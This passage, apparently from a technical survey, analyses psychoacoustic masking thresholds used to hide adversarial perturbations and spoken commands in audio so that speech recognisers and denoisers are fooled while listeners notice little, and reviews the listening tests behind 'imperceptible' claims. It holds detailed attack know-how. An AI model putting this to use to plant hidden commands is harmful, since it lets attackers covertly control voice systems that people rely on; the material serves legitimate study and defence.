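Under the model's formulas, turning the volume down can make a hidden sound audible, even though the sound itself gets quieter. Suppose the attacker adds a sound exactly at the threshold of 45.7 dB, one Bark above the 70 dB masker, and the listener plays the file 30 dB more quietly. The masker is now at 40 dB and the added sound at 15.7 dB. At 40 dB, the upward slope is as steep as the downward one, so the new threshold, including the threshold in quiet, is only 6.8 dB. The added sound exceeds it by about 9 dB.

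Turning the volume up can make the perturbation audible. In a window with no masker near 3,300 Hz, the perturbation at that frequency is inaudible only if it does not exceed the threshold in quiet. A sound at −5 dB is just inaudible there, but turning the volume up by 10 dB puts it 10 dB above the threshold.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* scales the samples to between −1 and 1 and converts them directly to sound pressure levels, instead of setting the loudest bin to 96 dB. This still assumes a playback volume, because a file contains no information about the loudspeaker or its settings. Xu and colleagues let the listeners in their test adjust the volume, which is a harder condition than the model assumes.

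The formula for the threshold in quiet also describes a single average listener. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that the range of frequencies people can hear shrinks with age. A perturbation near 8 kHz might therefore be inaudible to an older listener but not to a teenager. The average threshold is too high for some listeners and too low for others, so an attacker who wants nobody to notice has to use a lower threshold, based on the most sensitive listeners.

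### Treating every masker as a tone

Noise-like maskers hide more than tonal ones of the same level. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as tonal, so this choice never makes the threshold too high. For a noise-like sound such as "s", the computed threshold is lower than the ear's, which keeps the perturbation quieter than it needs to be. Treating a tonal sound such as a whistle as noise would allow a perturbation that people could hear.

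Their procedure is also conservative about noise because it counts only part of the noise's power. A hiss might have 20 bins of 50 dB each in the critical band around 1 kHz, for a total of 63 dB. A masker includes only a peak and its two neighbours, which total 54.8 dB, and the 0.5 Bark rule allows few other peaks in the band.

Ettenhofer and colleagues give up this caution to match hearing more closely. Their thresholds can be higher wherever the speech is noisy, so the attacker can add a louder perturbation there, but the result depends on the program identifying the maskers correctly.

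### Masking before and after a loud sound

Qin and colleagues compute each window's threshold from that window alone. Their threshold therefore drops as soon as the windows no longer contain a loud sound, even though the ear needs up to 200 ms to recover. Leaving out this forward masking is cautious, because the attacker avoids some places where listeners would not have noticed a perturbation.

Before a loud sound, the long window can cause the opposite error. If a word begins 100 ms into a 128 ms window, it raises the threshold for the quiet 100 ms before it, because the model treats everything in the window as simultaneous. Masking actually reaches back only about 20 ms. Much of the perturbation in that stretch also falls within earlier windows that end before the word and have a low threshold, which limits the error but doesn't remove it, especially just before the word begins. Shorter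 windows would help but would reduce frequency resolution. With 512 samples, a window lasts 32 ms but its bins are 31 Hz apart, so a critical band at low frequencies contains only about three bins.

Xu and colleagues say that their attack uses both temporal and frequency masking, but their threshold formulas are the same as Qin and colleagues' and have no term that links one window to the next. Temporal masking affects only their advice on frame length in the search for music to cover a command. In that search, they insert notes at the start of fixed-length frames and recommend frames of at most 200 ms because masking after a sound lasts about that long.

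*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* does add temporal masking to the computation, in an attack on programs that remove noise from speech. It uses windows of 512 samples that start 16 ms apart. For every window and frequency, it first computes the ordinary threshold, then extends it in both directions:

- to later windows, with an exponential decay of 0.02 per millisecond, cut to zero at 100 ms
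- to earlier windows, with a decay of 0.16 per millisecond, cut to zero at 20 ms

The final threshold is the highest applicable value. The paper doesn't specify whether the decay applies to decibels or to power, but decibels fit the cut-offs better. If the decay applies to decibels, a threshold of 50 dB falls to 36 dB in the next window and to 7 dB after 96 ms. In the window before, it gives only 4 dB.

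Temporal masking allows an attacker a somewhat larger perturbation. In one test, on a single recording and a single denoising model, the attack with temporal masking used thresholds 12 dB below the model's values. Without temporal masking, the thresholds could be only 8.4 dB below those values for the attack to do as much damage, a difference of about 3.6 dB. The decay rates are partly a matter of judgement, since they combine published results with the researchers' own listening. A stricter version doubles the rate of decay after a sound and lowers the thresholds by 16 dB.

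### From test tones to speech

The experiments behind these models mostly used simple sounds, such as a steady tone hidden by another tone or by a narrow band of noise. Speech has dozens of maskers that change from one moment to the next, and a perturbation may have energy in every bin. The formulas extend the simple case by adding up the effects of the maskers. The attack compares the perturbation with the threshold one bin at a time, without adding up its effects across bins.

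That comparison can miss audible noise. The critical band at 1 kHz contains about 20 bins. If the threshold is level across the band and the perturbation is 1 dB below it in each bin, every bin passes. But the ear adds up energy within a critical band, and 20 equal bins have 13 dB more power than one. The combined noise is therefore 12 dB above the level at which a single tone becomes audible.

This equals the 12 dB reduction in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, but the match may be a coincidence. The settings in that paper were chosen by listening to the results, and the paper does not attribute the audible noise to this or any other single assumption.

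## Attacks that use the masking threshold

A perturbation that stays below the masking threshold θ_x in every window and frequency bin should be inaudible, but it also has to change the transcript. Qin and colleagues add a penalty to the attack loss for every bin where the perturbation exceeds the threshold. Schönherr and colleagues instead shrink the updates in bins where the perturbation is already close to the threshold.

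### A penalty for bins above the threshold

Qin and colleagues minimise

attack loss(x + δ, t) + α · penalty,

where the penalty for one window is

(1/1025) · Σ_k max(p̄_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0).

Here p̄_δ(k) is the perturbation's level in bin k, in decibels, shifted by the same amount as the speech. The penalty is a hinge, like the margin loss, so a bin where the perturbation is below the threshold adds nothing.

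The thresholds around the 70 dB masker in the previous section show how this works:

| Position | Threshold | Perturbation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Bark below the masker | 9.4 dB | 20 dB | 10.6 dB |
| 1 Bark below | 34.6 dB | 30 dB | 0 |
| At the masker | 61.6 dB | 50 dB | 0 |
| 1 Bark above | 45.7 dB | 41 dB | 0 |

If these were the only four bins, the penalty would be 10.6/4 = 2.65, all of it from the quietest part of the perturbation. The attacker could raise the level at the masker from 50 to 60 dB without increasing the penalty.

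A real window has 1,025 bins, so a single audible bin adds little to the average, and a perturbation with a low penalty can still contain an audible whistle. A bin 30 dB over its threshold adds only 30/1,025 = 0.03. With α at its starting value of 0.05, that is 0.0015 in the weighted sum, about what the attacker gains by raising the probability of one target token from 0.9 to 0.9013. A perturbation 1 dB over the threshold in every bin has a penalty of 1.0, 34 times that of the single bin.

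Protopopov uses the same hinge in his attack on wav2vec 2.0 but takes the L2 norm of the excesses instead of their average. If he measures them in decibels, this norm penalises a whistle 30 dB over the threshold in one bin (a penalty of 30) almost as much as an excess of 1 dB in all 1,025 bins (a penalty of 32).

### Why Qin and colleagues need two stages

The first stage leaves out the masking threshold (α = 0) and runs for 1,000 steps under the shrinking max-norm limit described earlier to find a small perturbation that gives the target text. The second stage removes the limit and minimises the attack loss and the masking penalty together for 4,000 steps, with a learning rate of 1 for the first 3,000 steps and 0.1 for the rest. Samples of the perturbation can then exceed the old limit, as long as their energy falls where the speech masks it.

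Qin and colleagues start with a small perturbation because a large one is hard to hide. A perturbation 40 dB over the masking threshold has 100 times the permitted amplitude, and reducing it that much is likely to undo the change in the transcript. If the perturbation is only 6 dB over, its amplitude only has to be halved. They don't give failure rates for a one-stage version, so it is unclear how often this difficulty makes the attack fail.

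The weight α changes during the second stage:

- Every 20 steps, if the transcript matches the target, α increases by 20%.
- Every 50 steps, if it doesn't match, α decreases by 20%.

The longer interval after a failure gives the attack time to recover the target before the penalty weakens. Multiplying α by 1,000 takes 38 increases, and so at least 760 steps. On average, α stays level when the attack succeeds about a third of the time, because α can increase two and a half times as often as it can decrease.

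Many of the perturbations near the end of a run can therefore fail. The printed algorithm returns the last perturbation, so a program should store the best successful one during the run. All 1,000 published examples produced the target text, which suggests that Qin and colleagues did something like this.

Under Protopopov's rule, the weight starts at zero, rises by a fixed amount each time the attack succeeds in all the simulated rooms, and never falls. He planned to continue until the weight reached 1 but stopped at 0.15, because the number of steps needed grew exponentially. With the full simulation, 10,000 steps took just over two days.

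For attacks in rooms, Qin and colleagues combine the penalty with their simulated echoes but still compute the threshold from the original recording, which saves computing a new one for every room. This works approximately because a room changes the speech and the perturbation in roughly the same way. If it boosts a frequency by 5 dB, both the masker and the perturbation at that frequency rise by 5 dB, and the perturbation's excess over the threshold hardly changes. The match is not exact because a masker also hides sounds at other frequencies, which the room may boost by a different amount. In simulated rooms, the penalty reduced the share of exact matches from 62.96% to 49.65%.

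### What changes without the logarithm

Qin and colleagues define the penalty in decibels in the main text of their paper, but they explain in an appendix that they remove the logarithm because it can make the gradient unstable. The slope of a bin's level in decibels is 8.7/a, where a is the bin's amplitude, so it becomes very large for faint sounds and is undefined at zero.

Without the logarithm, the penalty compares powers:

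(1/1025) · Σ_k max(10^(p̄_δ(k)/10) − 10^(θ_x(k)/10), 0).

The same excess in decibels can now have very different costs:

| Threshold | Perturbation | Share of the decibel penalty | Share of the power penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.7 dB | 75.7 dB | 0.03 | 36,200 |
| 9.4 dB | 39.4 dB | 0.03 | 8.5 |
| 61.6 dB | 62.6 dB | 0.001 | 365 |

The bin 30 dB over a threshold of 45.7 dB is no longer negligible in the average, since it adds about 1,800 to the weighted sum even with α = 0.05. But a bin 1 dB over the highest threshold now adds 43 times as much as a bin 30 dB over the lowest, although a listener would be far more likely to hear the bin that is 30 dB over.

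The threshold θ_x determines which bins the power penalty covers, but because it is a constant, it doesn't affect the penalty's slope in those bins. Above the threshold, the penalty behaves like the squared L2 norm from the section on norms. Its slope is proportional to the perturbation's amplitude, so it is weakest on faint sounds in quiet parts of the spectrum. The attack can leave such a bin above its threshold if the attack loss has a steeper slope in the opposite direction, at least until α has grown enough.

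The starting value of 0.05 is presumably meant for the power version. Combining it with the decibel formula from the main text gives a far weaker penalty than the published attack used.

### Scaling the gradient instead

Schönherr and colleagues compute the room left in each bin by subtracting the level of the change to the audio, D, from the hearing threshold, H:

Φ = H − D.

To loosen the thresholds, the attack adds an allowance λ, in decibels, sets any negative result to zero, and rescales all the values to run from 0 to 1. At every step, it multiplies the gradient in each bin by that bin's rescaled value and by the threshold H, also rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second factor favours bins with a high threshold, regardless of how much of it the perturbation has used up. It is included because the first factor alone was not enough when only very small changes were acceptable.

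For example, suppose a clip has three bins and λ is 10 dB:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold H | 60 dB | 40 dB | 20 dB |
| Change D | 30 dB | 45 dB | 35 dB |
| Room Φ | 30 dB | −5 dB | −15 dB |
| With the allowance, negatives set to zero | 40 dB | 5 dB | 0 |
| Rescaled room | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rescaled threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of the gradient kept | 100% | 6% | 0% |

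The perturbation in bin 2 is already 5 dB over its threshold, but the allowance still lets it grow slowly. The perturbation in bin 3 stops changing because scaling multiplies its gradient by zero, which also removes any part of the gradient that would have made the perturbation quieter.

Even when λ is large, the attack puts most of its changes into the bins with the most room under the masking threshold. The rescaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so λ cancels out if it is large enough that no bin is negative.

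At the first step, before the attack has changed the audio, D is the logarithm of zero, so the room is infinite in every bin. The published description doesn't mention this case, so a program has to set a minimum for D.

### The audible excess φ

Schönherr and colleagues measure how far a perturbation exceeds the thresholds by averaging the excess over all bins and windows. They call this average φ.

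Their sign convention is inconsistent. Φ is H − D, so a positive value means that the perturbation is below the threshold, and they treat negative values as violations when they scale the gradient. But they define φ as the average of the positive values and describe these as above the threshold. In the three-bin example, that definition would give 30/3 = 10 dB, which is the unused room below the threshold, while the audible excess is (5 + 15)/3 = 6.7 dB.

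They probably used D − H for φ, because in the published results φ falls as they tighten the thresholds. The average excess should fall in that case, whereas the average unused room would normally rise as the perturbation gets quieter. However, *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, which Schönherr co-wrote, repeats the definition of Φ and states that negative values mean an excess.

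φ has the same weakness as an averaged penalty. A value of 5.5 dB could mean that every bin is 5.5 dB over its threshold, or that a quarter of them are 22 dB over and the rest are inaudible.

### What the thresholds cost

The 500-step test of forced alignment described earlier also measured what the thresholds cost:

| Version | WER against the target | Audible excess φ |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
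| Thresholds, λ = 20 dB | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Thresholds and forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The thresholds removed 4.6 dB of the average excess, but the attack then got most of the target words wrong. Even with forced alignment, the complete attack left an average excess of more than 5 dB.

Schönherr and colleagues also varied the allowance. These are the results for speech after 500 steps with forced alignment:

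| Allowance λ | WER against the target | Audible excess φ |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

An allowance of 50 dB removed a third of the excess and raised the WER by about five percentage points, as expected if a large λ still steers the changes towards bins with more room. Tightening the allowance from 20 to 10 dB raised the WER by 56 points but reduced the excess by only 0.8 dB.

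Scaling the gradient makes an audible perturbation less likely but doesn't prevent one. With λ = 0, the scaling blocks updates in every bin that has reached its threshold, yet the average excess over the threshold was still 3.05 dB. A single update can carry a bin past its threshold. The windows also overlap, so a change made for one frequency and window spreads to its neighbours.

More steps improved the transcript but added noise. At λ = 30 dB, going from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered the WER from 16.43% to 7.50% but raised φ from 5.88 to 6.85 dB. Music was easier to use than speech at the strictest setting, λ = 0, where music had a WER of 77.08% and a φ of 2.02 dB after 500 steps.

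With enough steps, even the strictest setting usually produced an exact match. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and targets at random, excluded targets too dense for the clip, and allowed up to 5,000 steps. They ran 100 attacks for each combination of audio type and λ, using three values of λ. Failures ranged from two, for speech with λ = 40 dB, to nine, for music with λ = 0.

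They nevertheless advise raising λ before adding steps, since each step can add noise. Their successful examples had an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 21.76 dB with λ = 20 dB and 19.38 dB with λ = 0. The stricter thresholds at λ = 0 led to a stronger perturbation, probably because the attack had to run longer.

### Adding a limit on total noise

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* applies gradient scaling to programs that remove noise from speech. The attacker wants the cleaned-up audio to contain a different sentence. Because scaling does not limit the total size of the perturbation, this attack drops the factor that depends only on H and adds an L2 limit, which it enforces after every step.

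The table gives results for a model that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech, averaged over 100 pairs of recordings after 150 steps. WER is the word error rate of Whisper's transcripts of the model's output, measured against the attacker's sentence.

| Allowance λ | L2 limit | WER | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | none | 23% | 7.7 dB |
| 20 dB | 10 | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 3 | 117% | 32.5 dB |
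| 40 dB | 10 | 20% | 10.0 dB |
| 0 dB | 10 | 137% | 7.9 dB |

At λ = 20 dB, a limit of 10 cut the noise power to less than a third without making the attack less accurate. Gradient scaling had evidently allowed a lot of noise that the attack didn't need. Setting λ to zero made both measures worse, just as it had worsened the SNR in the 2018 results. The attack used more of its budget on changes that did not produce the target sentence, because this setting blocked most of the useful directions.

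### How the two methods fail

If the penalty is zero in every window, the whole perturbation is below the computed threshold, which no value of λ can guarantee. The penalty can also correct a bin that is too loud by continuing to push it down, whereas gradient scaling leaves it unchanged. But the penalty need not reach zero. Qin and colleagues do not report how much of it remained in their finished examples, so their 100% success rate, which measures whether the attack kept the transcript, does not show that the perturbation stayed below the threshold.

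Suppose the perturbation has two bins with amplitude limits of 15 and 5, and the attack succeeds when the two amplitudes add up to a required total. If the total is 18, both the penalty and strict gradient scaling can find a solution within the limits, such as 14 and 4. If the total is 24, a successful attack must exceed the limits by at least 4 combined. The penalty allows this excess and the attack succeeds, while strict gradient scaling stops near 15 and 5 and the attack fails.

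When no perturbation below the masking threshold produces the target transcript, the penalty tends to leave the perturbation audible, while gradient scaling tends to miss the transcript. In practice, leakage between windows means that gradient scaling at λ = 0 can fail in both ways. Gradient scaling also needs less computation, because it doesn't have to start from a finished adversarial example and often succeeds within 500 steps, whereas the two-stage attack takes 5,000.

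The results don't show which method is better for a given recogniser, because Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, and the two groups used different thresholds, recordings and targets.

### Clipping to the threshold

An attacker can also enforce the threshold directly, just as clipping enforces a max-norm limit. After each step, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* lowers the amplitude of every bin above its threshold down to that threshold and leaves the phase unchanged. A bin at 50 dB with a threshold of 45.7 dB is 4.3 dB too loud, so the attack multiplies its amplitude by 0.61. Converting the result back to a waveform is more complicated because neighbouring windows share samples.

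In the paper's tests on denoising programs, clipping worked better than a variant of the penalty method, although the paper gives no figures for that comparison. With clipping, the attack reliably made the output of three of the four programs unintelligible. When the attack aimed for a particular sentence, it scored well on objective metrics, but a listener could barely hear that sentence in the output. Clipping may therefore be less useful for the targeted attacks that the penalty was designed for.

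Simulated echoes make clipping harder because the attacker controls the sound before the room changes it, but the threshold applies to the sound afterwards. The attack therefore has to search for a perturbation that meets the threshold once the echoes are added. In the paper, the thresholds were lowered by only 6 dB instead of 12 to keep the attack effective, and faint crackling became audible.

Masking is also poorly suited to universal perturbations. A single perturbation for several recordings has to stay below their lowest threshold in every bin and window, so a pause in any one recording means the perturbation must be much quieter there. Even when all the recordings shared the same background noise, which helped mask the perturbation, it caused only minor damage.

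### Weighting every frequency

Szurley and Kolter published another perceptual attack in 2019, against their version of DeepSpeech. Their perceptual loss has no hinge. It adds up the perturbation's power in every frequency bin and multiplies each by a weight that depends on the threshold:

perceptual loss = (1/2N) · Σ_n Σ_f w_n(f) · |δ_n(f)|², with w_n(f) = 10^(−β·θ_n(f)),

where n is one of N frames, f is the frequency, θ_n(f) is the masking threshold and β is 0.06.

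At a threshold of 10 dB the weight is 0.25, and at 60 dB it is 0.00025, so noise of the same power adds 1,000 times as much to the loss where the speech masks little. But the loss is above zero for any nonzero perturbation, so the attacker can still lower it by reducing noise that nobody could hear. It also adds no extra penalty when the noise in a bin rises above its threshold.

The loss contains no logarithm of the perturbation, which avoids the instability that Qin and colleagues met. Szurley and Kolter also rewrite it so that the attack can compute it from the samples without a Fourier transform at each step. For a frame of two samples, a and b, the transform gives a + b and a − b. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the weighted power is

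0.1(a + b)² + 1(a − b)² = 1.1(a² + b²) − 1.8ab.

The right-hand side uses only samples. It equals 0.4 for a smooth perturbation (1, 1) and 4 for a jagged one (1, −1), although both have the same L2 norm. The same method works for longer frames, using a matrix of coefficients that the attacker computes once for each frame.

The complete attack minimises

α · CTC loss + (1 − α) · perceptual loss subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

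Here a higher α gives less weight to audibility, the reverse of α in Qin and colleagues' attack. The paper's results table lists the attack without perceptual weighting as α = 0, but the formula and the text both imply α = 1. Setting α = 0 would remove the target sentence from the optimisation.

Szurley and Kolter attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings with the target "open the door". Every attack succeeded at both α = 1 and α = 0.8. The perceptual loss lowered the average SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, a 2.4-fold increase in noise power. But the average PESQ speech-quality score rose from 3.3 to 4.0, on a scale that ends at 4.5, because the attack moved the noise to frequencies where it affected the score less. The score kept improving as α fell to 0.4, but at 0.3 some attacks no longer produced the exact target.

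With α = 0.5, much of the perturbation in their plotted example lay at high frequencies during pauses. They attribute this to the threshold in quiet. Another possible cause is that they first adjust every frame to roughly the same intensity, which can set the thresholds too high in pauses.

### Perceptual losses that do not compute a threshold

Some attacks replace the masking threshold with features that roughly follow hearing. *FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020), an attack on speaker identification, compares the Mel-frequency cepstra of the original and altered audio. For each frame, the loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. The angle doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the loss between (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, is zero.

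Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the altered audio, using the perceptual loss and a margin between speakers as the objective. The average PESQ score was 4.37, but it fell to 1.44 when they replaced the perceptual loss with the mean squared error. More than 99% of the attacks succeeded with either loss. The choice of distortion metric clearly affected audio quality, but causing a speaker to be misidentified is easier than making a recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence.

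*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) minimises the L2 norm of the ratio of the perturbation to the audio that carries it. The same change therefore adds much less to the loss in a loud passage than in a quiet one. This captures part of masking without a Fourier transform, but does not account for frequency. If the attack computes the ratio sample by sample, it also heavily penalises changes where a loud wave crosses zero. A separate loss brings the Mel-frequency cepstrum closer to that of the spoken command, which makes the attack stronger but could also make the command easier to hear.

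Researchers have also begun to train networks to predict what listeners notice. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) built a perceptual distance on top of a pretrained music model. Its rank correlation with listeners' judgements, where 1 means the metric ranks the clips exactly as listeners do, was 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the SNR and 0.31 for PEMO-Q, an older model based on hearing research.

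The listeners compared clips altered by random noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression, not by perturbations optimised against a recogniser. During training, the network also received a description of each alteration and its settings. The network's advantage might therefore be smaller on adversarial noise, which has no such simple description.

Another problem with learned metrics is that an attack optimising one can fool the metric's network, just as it fools a recogniser, and improve the score without making the audio sound better. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports this problem with the neural networks it used to measure how badly an attack had damaged speech. The networks were reasonably useful for judging finished attacks, but when the attack optimised their scores directly, it made the denoising program output adversarial noise against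 the scoring network.

For attacks that generate new speech, a perceptual loss can improve both the audio quality and the attack's success. When *Beyond Waveform Robustness* removed the perceptual terms from the loss of its vocoder-based attack, the audio quality fell and the attack caused fewer transcription errors. The paper suggests that these terms keep the features within the range that the vocoder can turn into natural speech. The attacks on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo add a perturbation directly to the waveform and don't use a vocoder, so they may not benefit in the same way.

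## Listening tests and perceptual quality scores

The masking threshold predicts what people will not hear, and listening tests check whether the prediction holds. Papers that call their examples "imperceptible" or "stealthy", however, may have tested any of four different claims:

- Listeners cannot make out the hidden command.
- Listeners still understand the original speech.
- Listeners do not notice noise when they hear the altered clip alone.
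- Listeners cannot tell the altered clip from the original when they hear both.

If people cannot tell the two clips apart, the other three claims hold as well for the adversarial clip as for the original. The reverse is not true, because a loud hiss can hide the command and leave the original words clear, but everyone would still hear the hiss.

A researcher who calls a perturbation inaudible needs to show that listeners cannot tell the adversarial audio from the original. An attacker may not need this because, as Schönherr and colleagues point out, the victim normally never hears the original.

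### The hidden command

Yuan and colleagues, who hid spoken commands in songs, surveyed 204 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person listened to 26 altered songs, which were about 20 seconds long and had the command in four or five seconds in the middle. Listeners then said whether they had heard anything abnormal, and those who heard words that weren't in the lyrics had to write them down.

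| Altered songs | Knew the song | Noticed something abnormal | Recognised the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft music | 13% | 15% | 0% |
| Rap | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| Popular | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Rock | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| Loudspeaker versions, six songs | 19.5% | 65% | 0% |

No listener identified any word of a command, which is good evidence for the first claim. The figures for abnormality are harder to interpret because the listeners heard only altered songs. Some people would probably call an untouched recording noisy too, so the 15% for soft music may include many false alarms.

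Yuan and colleagues recommend soft music as the best carrier, but few listeners knew those songs, so most had nothing to compare them with. The survey lasted five to six minutes, but playing all 26 of its 20-second clips takes almost nine. Unless one of these figures is wrong, the participants did not hear every clip in full.

About two thirds of listeners noticed something in the loudspeaker versions. On average, 40% blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% thought the noise came from the song itself. Listeners who blamed the equipment heard the perturbation but didn't suspect an attack, which may be good enough for an attacker.

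Yakura and Sakuma, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), gave listeners much more help. They tested each of six clips on 25 people, playing it three times. After the first playing, they asked whether anything sounded abnormal. They then told listeners that the clip contained a voice and asked what words they could hear, if any. After the third playing, they asked listeners to choose from eight phrases. For five of the clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

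Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their examples "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans". Their phrase test supports only the first claim, that the examples sound like noise, since a listener who calls a sound noise has noticed it. Qin and colleagues also say that one of the perturbations was stronger than the original audio.

### The original words

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to write down what they heard, and checked the transcripts against both the hidden and the original text. The listeners sat in a soundproof room with headphones and could repeat each clip as often as they liked. They all heard the same 21 sentences, but in randomly assigned versions. Nine were originals, nine were adversarial examples (three each for an allowance λ of 0, 20 and 40 dB above the hearing thresholds), and three were the perturbation alone.

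The listeners' word error rate (WER) was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the adversarial examples. The errors on the originals are unsurprising, because the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. Measured against the hidden text, their WER was far above 100%, and the only matching words were short, common words such as "is" and "the" that the original sentence also contained. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation when it was played alone, which is a stricter test than the song survey because no other sound covered the command.

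The test included only attacks that succeeded within 500 steps. Each further step can add noise, so examples that needed more steps might have disturbed listeners more.

In studies with one-word commands, listeners still understood the original command after the audio was altered. In *SirenAttack* (2019), they recognised 93.5% of the clean commands and 92.0% of the altered ones, and none of them heard the attacker's command. In Vadillo and Santana's study, listeners made nine mistakes on 110 clean clips and four on 106 altered ones.

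But people can understand speech through a lot of noise, so these results don't show that the perturbation was quiet. In the *SirenAttack* study, 38.5% of participants called the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% called them noisy. The paper still describes the attack as stealthy, because only 7% of participants thought the noise came from the clips themselves.

### Three questions about the same speech

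Qin and colleagues asked three questions about the same clips, so their results show how much the wording matters. They made two adversarial versions of each of 100 recordings, both with the same target sentence. One version came from their own attack, which penalises sound above the masking threshold, and the other from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which limits only a norm.

Eighty people were recruited on Mechanical Turk, and three were removed for giving wrong answers to questions with obvious answers. Each person wore headphones, answered 20 questions of one type, and could replay the clips at will.

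| Question | No alteration | With masking | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (Yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which clip sounds more natural? (Chose the original) | 50% by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (Yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The first column is essential. People reported noise in 19% of the clean clips and heard a difference in 15% of the pairs that were exactly the same. A simple model corrects for this by assuming that listeners detect the perturbation in a share d of cases and otherwise answer as they would without one. For the masked clips, the three questions give:

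- noise: 0.23 = 0.19 + 0.81·d, so d is 5%
- more natural clip: 0.66 = 0.5 + 0.5·d, so d is 32%
- identical pair: 0.76 = 0.85·(1 − d), so d is 11%

For the attack that limits only a norm, the same calculation gives 58%, 64% and 72%. Masking made the perturbation much harder to hear on all three questions, but the detection rate for the masked clips depended on the question. Qin and colleagues call the question about identical clips the most difficult, yet listeners detected the masked perturbation more often when they had to pick the more natural clip. Listeners who are unsure whether two clips differ can call them identical, whereas a forced choice can reveal a faint impression that they wouldn't otherwise report.

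The paper's title calls its examples imperceptible. Answers to the first question support this for people who hear a clip on its own, since the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant (though that doesn't prove there is none), but answers to the second question contradict it for people who can compare clips. Practice also helped a little, as listeners were about 3% better at telling adversarial clips from clean ones in the second half of the test.

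### Clips made to survive playback

Qin and colleagues repeated all three tests with examples that they had optimised for the echoes of simulated rooms, and these were easy to hear:

| Question | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Reported noise | 100% | 83% |
| Picked out the original | 97% | 89% |
| Judged the pair different | 95% | 71% |

When listeners compared the two versions directly, they judged the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. However, most people still heard the perturbation with masking.

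In this round, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the clean clips were easier to recognise because the altered ones in the same test were so obvious. A percentage from a listening test therefore depends on the other clips in the test, so comparing raw percentages between papers is risky.

### Quiet and loud recordings

The loudness of the original recording can affect listening test results more than the question put to listeners does. Vadillo and Santana tested 18 people on one-word commands, using perturbations that each had to work on every recording of a command. They chose this type because perturbations made for single recordings had seemed clearly imperceptible in their first trials. They divided the recordings into three groups by average level and gave each group to six people.

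The main test was an ABX test, in which a listener hears a clean clip and an altered clip in random order, then hears one of them again and has to say which it was. A listener who hears no difference is right half the time.

| Level of the original | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38–72% |

A loud voice masks a perturbation that is obvious in a quiet recording. Listeners rated how natural the clips sounded on a scale from 1 (clearly an artificial noise) to 5 (clearly no artificial noise). Among the quiet recordings, 86.9% of the altered clips received a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. Among the loud recordings, altered clips received a 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean ones.

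Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners can't tell the altered clips from the originals when the originals are loud, but 36 trials per group are too few to be sure. If the true rate of correct answers were 72%, the top of the confidence interval, listeners would hear the difference in 44% of trials and guess in the rest.

The results were much clearer for the other two groups, the quiet and medium recordings, where listeners detected almost all the perturbations. This counts against the −32 dB limit that earlier papers treated as acceptable, because about nine in ten of the perturbed commands met it.

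The assumption that one fixed limit on decibel distance is safe for every recording failed, but this doesn't show that the metric ranks clips wrongly. The same perturbation has a less negative decibel distance on a quiet recording than on a loud one, so the metric changes in the right direction.

### Ratings from 0 to 100

A MUSHRA test, a standard method in audio coding, measures how bad a perturbation sounds, whereas the tests so far measure whether people notice it. Listeners hear the original and then rate several unlabelled versions of it from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). One of these is the original again, and another is a poor version called the anchor. Both help researchers find participants who aren't listening carefully.

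Schönherr and colleagues ran this test with 30 people in a soundproof room. They used three clips each of speech, music and birdsong, with λ at 0, 20 and 40 dB. The anchor was an adversarial example made without hearing thresholds. They excluded anyone who rated the hidden original below 90 more than 15% of the time, which meant on at least two of the nine clips. They also excluded anyone who rated the anchor above 90 that often. This left 27 people.

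The original nearly always received 100, and the unmasked examples received the lowest ratings for every clip. The masked examples scored significantly higher than the unmasked ones but usually lower than the original, except on one of the birdsong clips, where they often scored above 80, close to the original.

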